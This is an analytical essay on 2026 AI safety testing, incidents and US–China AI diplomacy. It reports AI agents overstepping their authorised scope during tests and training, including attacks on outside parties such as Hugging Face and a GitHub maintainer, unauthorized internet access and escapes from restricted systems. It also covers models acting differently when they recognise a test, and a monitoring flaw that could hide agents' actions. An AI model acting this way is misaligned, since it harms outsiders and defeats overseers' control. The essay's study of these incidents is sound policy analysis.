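Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about one run in five. The task was very hard and the usual filters were off, so this rate may not hold for ordinary tasks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that there was no permitted way to succeed. But AISI also saw the agent overstep in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

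The instructions were also unclear about internet use. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use their internet access. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told to leave third parties alone.

AISI also doesn't know whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour is less sinister, but accepting the code would have exposed the maintainer's users just as much. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it.

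The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI told GitHub, the website where most of the behaviour took place, helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted others affected. It plans to monitor tests as they happen and to require a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. METR will review the incident independently.

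AISI deserves credit for finding and publishing the problem, but a public safety body had still exposed outsiders to the models it was testing for danger. Governments that want to test more models, earlier and with fewer safeguards, will need much better containment than AISI had in July.

### What would a clean result have proved?

Suppose that none of the 122 runs had gone wrong. It would be natural to conclude that the models were safe, but the numbers allow a much weaker conclusion. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is

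(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs falls to 5 percent when the true failure rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 122 runs, 3/*n* is about 2.5 percent, so a tester who saw no failures could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 2.5 percent, but not that it was much lower.

A rate of 2.5 percent is far too high for systems that companies use on a large scale. If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents had each been doing a comparable task, about 750 would have misbehaved at that rate. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without misbehavior. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, for each attempt at its 32-step attack. At that length, 30,000 runs could use up to 3 trillion tokens.

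In the July results, for example, the five other models had 44 clean runs between them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent even if all five behave alike. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. These weren't entirely independent, because some agents found material that earlier ones had left behind, so the 44 runs may provide less evidence than 44 independent runs would.

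More runs would not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from the user. Across their tests, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, which would not make them safer in real use.

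If a model overstepped in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised nine tests out of ten, testers would see it overstep in 1 percent of runs. They would have a 29 percent chance of seeing no failures in 122 runs. If they saw none, they might announce that the rate was probably below 2.5 percent, when in real use it was 10 percent. OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show.

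The July incident suggests that making tests more like real work is a partial answer. The agents had a real internet connection and interacted with real people, and they behaved worse than AISI expected. But this realism also made the test dangerous, so testers need convincing copies of the outside world, which are expensive to build.

Capability tests have a different weakness, because models are becoming too capable for them to measure. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. AISI likewise said in April that simulations without defenders would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. The newer version of Mythos Preview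 then finished both of AISI's simulations.

A test on which models already get the top score can still show that a model has passed a capability threshold, which is enough for some rules. If a regulator restricts every model that can take over a small company's network, it doesn't need to know how much further the model could go. But it will struggle to set the next threshold, or to notice that a new version is twice as capable as the last. Regulators therefore have to fund harder tests before models reach the top score on the current ones.

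### Incidents before release

The two OpenAI incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026 began before the models involved were available to the public. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test. On 20 September, another model gained limited, unauthorized internet access during a training run, an incident OpenAI said it had contained. A government that examined models only just before release would have missed both.

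Even OpenAI was slow to understand the first attack. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. European officials learned of it later still. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

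Anthropic had a similar delay. It disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April. OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number doesn't show how serious each case was, but it suggests that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

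Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. A model inside the company may have access to the code, computers and training data that will produce its successor. In Apollo's example, a misaligned model tries to corrupt the next one. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after a warning. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check any of this.

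Earlier testing would not have guaranteed success either. AISI's July test might have given a useful warning if the institute had run it a month sooner on the models that attacked Hugging Face. But if those models overstepped as rarely as Sol did, in about one run in 35, testers who ran them 35 times would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Tests before release remain useful against misuse, since a terrorist usually can't use a model until its developer offers it to customers. In the story of Calder and Heron, the government's test came early enough for the controller's maker to issue a patch. It would have been too late if Heron had broken into a water company during its own training.

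### Who stopped anything?

Companies ordered most of the pauses that followed these incidents. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements while continuing to hold back some smaller experiments. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber tests of its models and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

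OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after the September incident. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

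Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company's own tests can change a commercial decision without a government order.

The US Commerce Department did issue one binding order on 12 June, using export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, and Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The government worried that users might be able to bypass the safeguards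 that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws.

Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

| When, in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legally binding? | How long it lasted |
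|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | About three weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training | No | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| August | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training | No | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | No | 11 days |
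| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Not known |

The June order shows that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model almost overnight, even without a law on AI safety. But it was a poor template for regulation, because the company said it had not seen the evidence and nobody outside the government could judge whether the response was proportionate. It was also aimed at a different danger, people misusing a model, whereas the July incidents involved agents that overstepped on their own. Less than four weeks after Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

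Companies can respond faster than any regulator when they discover a problem themselves. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which suggests that it began on the day of the incident. But OpenAI alone decided how long to pause and which fixes were good enough. It had a strong incentive to decide quickly, because each extra week would have given its competitors an advantage.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competitive pressure can weaken a company's commitments. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore offers the least protection in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

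The change has a reasonable defence. A company that stops alone may do little for safety if less careful competitors carry on, and Anthropic did suspend some of its work in August, after dropping the pledge. But other companies and governments can't plan around a commitment that a company can withdraw whenever it becomes expensive. A voluntary pledge could replace a rule only if the company kept it even when doing so was expensive.

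### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union is the best current test of whether binding rules work better. On 24 August, three weeks after the EU's enforcement powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can also evaluate models before their release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

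The Commission has moved more slowly on the summer's incidents. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Euronews reported that month that the AI Office was already investigating both companies, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. OpenAI will have gone through its pauses, released Astra and resumed training before the Commission decides whether to open a case.

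The law may not clearly cover what happened, either. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and the attacks came from models that the companies were testing internally. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have strict rules for models on the market but a gap in its rules for internal testing, the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

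A slow investigation can still be useful, because a large fine in 2027 would give every developer a reason to contain its agents better. But it will not stop an agent that has already escaped, and because developers release new models every few months, any resulting rules may be a generation behind the newest systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Advocates of testing respond that these failures are reasons to start testing earlier. They want embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its own safety staff. These evaluators could examine a model during training, read incident reports, and check whether the company's monitoring works.

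Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests can mislead and to own no shares in the company they assess.

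The best evidence that this approach can work is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research published the results in October, after carrying out the review earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. No test of a finished model would have revealed this, because the flaw was in the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

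Six independent researchers can't watch everything in a company the size of Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who compares them unfavourably with the large teams of examiners inside big banks. He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he thinks people should treat the arrangement as a pilot.

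The objection is less serious if evaluators choose their work carefully. Six people could read all of the 50 or so cases that Anthropic's monitoring refers to staff each week, but they would learn more by checking what the monitoring misses, for instance by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the developer makes a specific safety claim, such as that its monitors cover every agent, and the evaluators try to disprove it. A small team can do that with one good counterexample, although confirming the claim would take many more people.

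Apollo also warns that the whole effort could fail if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if the company ignores their findings. Apollo hopes to do these evaluations itself, so it has an interest in seeing the practice spread, but its warnings are more credible because they count against its own product.

OpenAI's arrangement for embedded evaluators is weaker than Anthropic's. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and allows that the arrangement may be a first step, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention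 the earlier, stronger pledge.

Staff also need to feel free to speak to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on staff for information will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

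Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has settled who should pay them. If the companies pay, an evaluator may worry that publishing harsh findings will lose it the next contract. A levy on all large developers, collected by a public body, would make evaluators' funding less dependent on their findings.

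### What legal force would add

Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same promise in September, but within about two months their arrangements were quite different. This is the best evidence for writing the terms into law. A law could give every evaluator the same access, protect employees who answer evaluators' questions, and stop a company from ending an evaluation because it disliked the results. It could also require companies to report incidents during training and testing directly to governments, which would then not have to rely on a blog to learn about them.

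A government rule might help most when a company decides whether to resume training. After the September incident, OpenAI investigated its own systems, approved its own repairs and restarted training after 11 days. A rule could have required an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs first. If that had taken two more weeks, OpenAI would have lost two weeks of training on its best models, which is a large loss for the company but much smaller than the harm an uncontained agent might do.

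A compulsory check is limited by the ability of the people who do it. AISI, one of the most experienced public testers in the world, took up to three days to notice that agents in its own test were targeting outsiders. An agency with fewer specialists might approve repairs that didn't work, and the company could then cite the approval after the next incident. This is a reason to require more than one kind of evidence before training resumes.

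The evidence for earlier access is fairly strong, because both of OpenAI's major incidents began before release. The evidence for embedded evaluators is promising but comes mainly from one pilot review. The evidence for legal force is mostly indirect and comes from the uneven record of voluntary promises, because the United States has never required such access and, as of early December, the EU had not opened formal proceedings over the summer's incidents.

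## How each route affects relations between the United States and China

American officials have few of the powers that advocates of early testing want, partly because many politicians believe that using them would help China. In September 2026 a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that if Congress rushed, the United States "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", and Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

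### Would testing cost the United States its lead?

The American lead in AI is small on some measures and large on others. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

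Scores like these can make a gap look smaller than it is. If an American model gets 97 percent of the questions right and a Chinese model gets 94 percent, the Chinese model is only 3 percentage points behind but makes twice as many mistakes. Public benchmarks also miss models that companies use internally before release. The American lead in chips looks much bigger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

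The benchmark gap shrank by four-fifths while federal testing was voluntary, so mandatory tests can't have caused this, though they could have narrowed the gap further had they been in place. How long a test delays a company depends on what the company may do with the model during testing.

Suppose an American company builds a new generation of models every four months, using each to help build the next, and a government review takes a month. If only the public release has to wait, customers get every model a month late, but the delay never grows, because the company's staff can use the new model during the review. If the staff have to wait too, each generation takes five months. After 20 months the company has built four generations, while an unregulated rival working at the original pace has built five, enough to erase a four-month lead.

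OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 began before release, so testing a model before internal use is more valuable than testing it before release, but it also causes more delay. Embedded evaluators could avoid much of that delay by working while the model trains.

Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI's pauses in August and September stopped some of its training for about 25 days in total, nearly as long as the 30 days that the American executive order allows for a review. A test that prevented one such pause would make up for much of the time it took.

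A late release may also do more commercial than military harm. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points out, in remarks reported by China Daily, that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American companies everywhere. A month's delay might therefore lose an American company some foreign customers without giving China's armed forces anything new. Johnson's argument is weak against a 30-day review before release, but stronger against a rule that keeps companies from using their own models for research, at least if China has no similar rule.

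### How each route can alarm a rival

American caution doesn't necessarily reassure China. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Beijing some grounds for this view in September. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "narratives of threat". Under Amodei's plan, American companies can be careful only if China stays behind, and China seems to have little reason to welcome that.

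Export controls make the suspicion worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A regulator may want chip controls to keep track of who can train dangerous models, but they also slow a rival's whole industry.

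The choice of tester also affects how China views the testing. The June order assigns the classified testing to the National Security Agency, which spies on China. A Chinese planner could reasonably suspect that the agency wants the best hacking models for its own use and is using safety as an excuse. A civilian agency with a published test would look less threatening, although China might still assume that US intelligence agencies see the results.

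Under deterrence, the alarm comes from more drastic preparations. If the United States moved its best researchers and their computers to a secret site under a mountain, China could see the move as a bid for a strategic monopoly, even if the United States only wanted to keep out thieves and drones.

Ordinary policies can send the same signal. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. He may have been thinking mainly of jobs and investment, but a foreign government could see an effort to concentrate computing power under Washington's sole control. His administration also calls all AI "super intelligence", so if an American official promises to speed it up, a Chinese analyst can't tell from the words whether this means better office software or the project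 that MAIM is supposed to deter.

Preparations for sabotage are even harder to distinguish from preparations for war. A state can't disable a power plant at a day's notice unless its hackers already have access, so a credible threat requires intrusions months or years ahead. In February 2024 American agencies accused a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon of hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. If the agencies had found a similar intrusion at a plant that powers a large data centre, they could not have known whether it was meant to stop a training run or to hinder the defence of Taiwan.

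A government can keep testing and still avoid most of the alarm that the institutional route causes by publishing its standards, choosing a civilian tester, and keeping export controls separate from safety rules. Alarm is harder to reduce under the deterrence route, because a state that removed its hidden access to a rival's power plants would also lose its fastest way of carrying out its threat.

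### What could each side check?

Both governments would have less to fear if they could verify each other's claims. Verification methods differ in what they prove and how many secrets they reveal.

The simplest check is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count the chips, compare the number with a register and read the power meters. This can prove that 100,000 declared chips are where their owner says they are, but not what they have been doing. To show that, the owner could save regular snapshots of its work and let the inspectors repeat some of it on a computer they trust. If the results match, the declared work took place. Inspectors who repeated a random 5 percent of the intervals between snapshots would have about a 92 percent chance of catching an owner who had faked 50 of them, but only a 5 percent chance if the owner had faked one.

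Inspection visits reveal the layout of the site, which could help a rival sabotage it. Repeating the training work to check it may also reveal valuable code. Nuclear arms control agreements have used equipment counts, but no two rival governments are known to have checked each other's AI training this way.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a way to protect the code, though they admit it is speculative. An AI system inside the data centre would read the code and records and report only "yes" or "no" on whether the project was keeping the agreement, which would reveal almost nothing else. Unlike a human inspector, the system could be wiped after each inspection.

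Both sides would first have to trust the inspecting system. China would worry that an American model had been instructed to overlook American violations, and the owner of the data centre could give the system false or incomplete records. A verdict without the evidence behind it is also weak support in a dispute. If the two countries held 200 inspections a year and the system wrongly reported a violation in 1 percent of them, it would make about two false accusations. To rebut one, the accused country might have to reveal the secrets the system was meant to protect.

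Hardware-enabled guarantees would place a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it could prove what the chip had done and limit what the chip could do next. A company might use it to show, for example, that none of its chips had been used in a training run above an agreed size. *Part III* of a series on these guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival countries could come to trust them.

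They consider three approaches to the design. Governments could adapt existing security components. This would be quickest, but companies designed most of these components for lower stakes, and a rival might suspect a hidden flaw. People have long speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Experts from both sides could instead design new components together and make each other justify every choice. If the two sides couldn't cooperate that far, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost.

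A good design doesn't help if the factory can change it, so Aarne and Petrie want cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories, tests by someone other than the manufacturer, and a close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but a chance below 10 percent if there were 100.

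The sampling would therefore work best against a state trying to train a large model in secret, because that takes many chips. It would do much less to stop theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. A state could also avoid the guarantees by stockpiling older chips or making new ones in a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for such cheating, so verification would supplement spying rather than replace it.

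A joint off-switch could use the same hardware. Each chip would run only with a permit that expired every few weeks, and the governments would renew the permits together. If either government could refuse renewal alone, the United States could shut down China's AI industry during a trade dispute, and China could do the same in return. If a shutdown required both to agree, a cheating government could block it to protect its own project. The governments could compromise by letting either side order a pause of a few days, long enough for an inspection but too short to cripple an economy. Even then, as Aarne and Petrie warn of permit systems in general, a hidden flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

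| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and, with repeated work, whether the declared work took place | The site's layout and defences, and possibly some code | Counting is familiar, but rivals have not tried to check AI work |
| AI inspector that returns a verdict | Whether the records it sees break the agreed rule | Little beyond the verdict, until someone disputes it | Speculative |
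| Guarantees on chips | What a chip has done and what it is unable to do | Only the agreed facts, if the design is sound | Components exist, but no design that both countries trust |
| Joint off-switch | That chips stop without a permit | How many chips depend on permits, and where permits go | Needs trusted hardware and an agreed rule for refusing permits |

An agreement starting in 2027 would have to rely mainly on registers, site visits and spies. These could show whether a country was hiding a giant data centre, but would be much worse at showing whether AI systems in a known data centre were designing their successors.

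### What the two governments have agreed

The diplomacy of 2026 has not extended to any of these methods. In May, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, China announced that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. The first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and American officials proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

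During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments announced these agreements, but their accounts differ. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. China's official account also said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

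In its account, the United States promised less. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that this account didn't define an "incident". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 10 November Bessent set a somewhat larger goal when he said he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would make the institutional route a subject of diplomacy. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggesting that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

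The governments again gave different accounts after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese statement said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Much depends on what counts as involvement, since a commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in some sense. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details.

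The dialogue due by November had a date, the 27th, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether it took place remains unconfirmed.

An account linked to Chinese state television, 玉渊谭天, lists three possible subjects for the November dialogue on AI between China and the United States in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: shared grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a broader framework that gives more countries a voice. The reporting rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what to disclose, and what happens if a country fails to report. The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could build trust with China first while Washington moves slowly.

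Experts outside government want to start with smaller steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a panel in October that the two sides could start by discussing incidents that were already public and share more as they went along. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, which have included work on a common glossary. Shared definitions matter because governments can't know when to call each other about an "incident" if they haven't agreed on what the word means.

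A crisis line between the two countries helps only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Contacts have improved since then, and the two militaries held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But an AI incident could spread within hours, and nobody has said publicly which officials in each country would make or take the call.

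### Confidence-building without arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and make accidental escalation less likely. She doesn't count them as arms control because they don't limit what either country builds or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

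By that standard, the September agreement could be worth having even if both countries kept racing. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company. If the US government reports the break-in within an hour, names the company and describes how to recognise the agents, Chinese officials have a reason to wait before retaliating. The report wouldn't need to reveal anything about American training runs. Confidence-building would be much less useful against a secret bid for dominance, because the state making the bid would have no reason to report it.

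Lonergan also notes that China worries that AI endangers Communist Party rule as well as international security. This could make it hard for the two countries to agree on a common list of incidents. China might want to report a foreign chatbot that spreads banned political material, while the United States would probably call that free speech.

Political conditions for anything stronger are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and China was never a party to it. The treaty had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed regular inspections. The two sides completed more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time on 19 November, they agreed only to keep discussing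 nuclear risks.

If governments let New START lapse, even though it covered missiles that can be counted, they may not soon accept a treaty on software. New START failed as relations between Russia and the West collapsed over Ukraine, not because inspectors were unable to count warheads. Its history is therefore better evidence of whether rivals will keep an agreement through a political crisis than of whether they can check one. The United States and China could easily have such a crisis over Taiwan.

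Most experts quoted this autumn share the pessimism about treaties. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings panel that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Chan told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump felt free to approve talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. Diplomacy that depends on that confidence is fragile if Chinese models are only 3 percent behind.

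### Can the routes work together?

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to agreement. In their view, the threat of sabotage first leads governments to accept inspections, and sabotage then serves as the penalty for cheating.

Inspections would also make the threat safer to use. If the suspected country let inspectors in, they could provide the second, independent sign that a spy agency needs to rule out false alarms. Each government would still need public institutions to make its own companies follow the agreement.

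But sabotage works against the incident channel. Beijing would more easily believe Washington's claim that a company's agents had attacked a Chinese network by accident if the United States weren't known to sabotage Chinese AI projects. Under MAIM, covert sabotage is an accepted part of policy, and blaming a rogue agent would be an obvious cover story. Deniability makes covert sabotage less likely to start a war, but it would also make honest explanations of accidents harder to accept.

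Inspections also conflict with deterrence because a register of data centres that shows inspectors where to go would also show a saboteur what to hit. A state that expects attacks will therefore want to keep its register secret or protect the sites on it, but under MAIM it is supposed to do neither. A promise not to attack declared sites could help, as long as both sides still treated undeclared sites as legitimate targets. States would then have a reason to declare their projects, which would be safer on the register than off it. For that to work, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to narrow the threat they propose, since a dangerous project on the register would be off limits until inspectors had found a violation.

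The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes extending MAIM, which raises the question of how many states should be able to carry out the threat. Suppose each state has a 30 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent with two states and 83 percent with five. But if each state also has a 5 percent chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack rises from about 10 percent with two states to 23 percent with five. Adding states would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also make mistaken attacks more likely, and an agreement would need more signatures.

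The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues for reaching an agreement early. One good reason is that delay increases the number of chips without guarantee processors, which inspectors would have to find and track. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced AI chips and the number doubles every year. If every new chip had a guarantee processor from now on, then in two years 10 million of the 40 million chips would lack one. If governments waited two years to begin, all 40 million would lack one. An early agreement also gives states more to lose by cheating, since many years of cooperation lie ahead.

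However, negotiators would have to set limits before they knew which ones mattered. A limit on the size of training runs could become useless if the danger came from thousands of research agents in ordinary data centres. Aarne and Petrie sensibly expect thresholds to need monitoring and renegotiation, but each renegotiation would give either side a chance to leave.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, doubts that China would comply at all. Some evidence supports this doubt. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. China could likewise question American reliability, since Trump left the Iran nuclear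 deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

The 2015 agreement had no inspections and no agreed penalty, so its failure is stronger evidence against trusting promises than against verified limits. An AI agreement without verification would probably fail too. Verification alone wouldn't be enough, because a government that discovered cheating would still have to respond. Cutting off chips would hurt China less as it learned to make its own, and a cyberattack on a data centre could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

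Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Wang's at Carnegie, proposes a combination he calls "AI safety in parallel", which depends on neither trust nor sabotage. Each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. The two could still exchange methods, such as how to build test environments that agents can't escape or how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI both failed to contain their agents in 2026, so each country would gain from better techniques even if the other used them too.

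Parallel safety wouldn't stop a state determined to race, and some shared techniques might help a rival build more capable models. But this approach requires much less of the two governments. Chinese rules that kept AI agents from escaping would protect Americans even if China had promised Washington nothing, and China would have its own reasons to enforce them.
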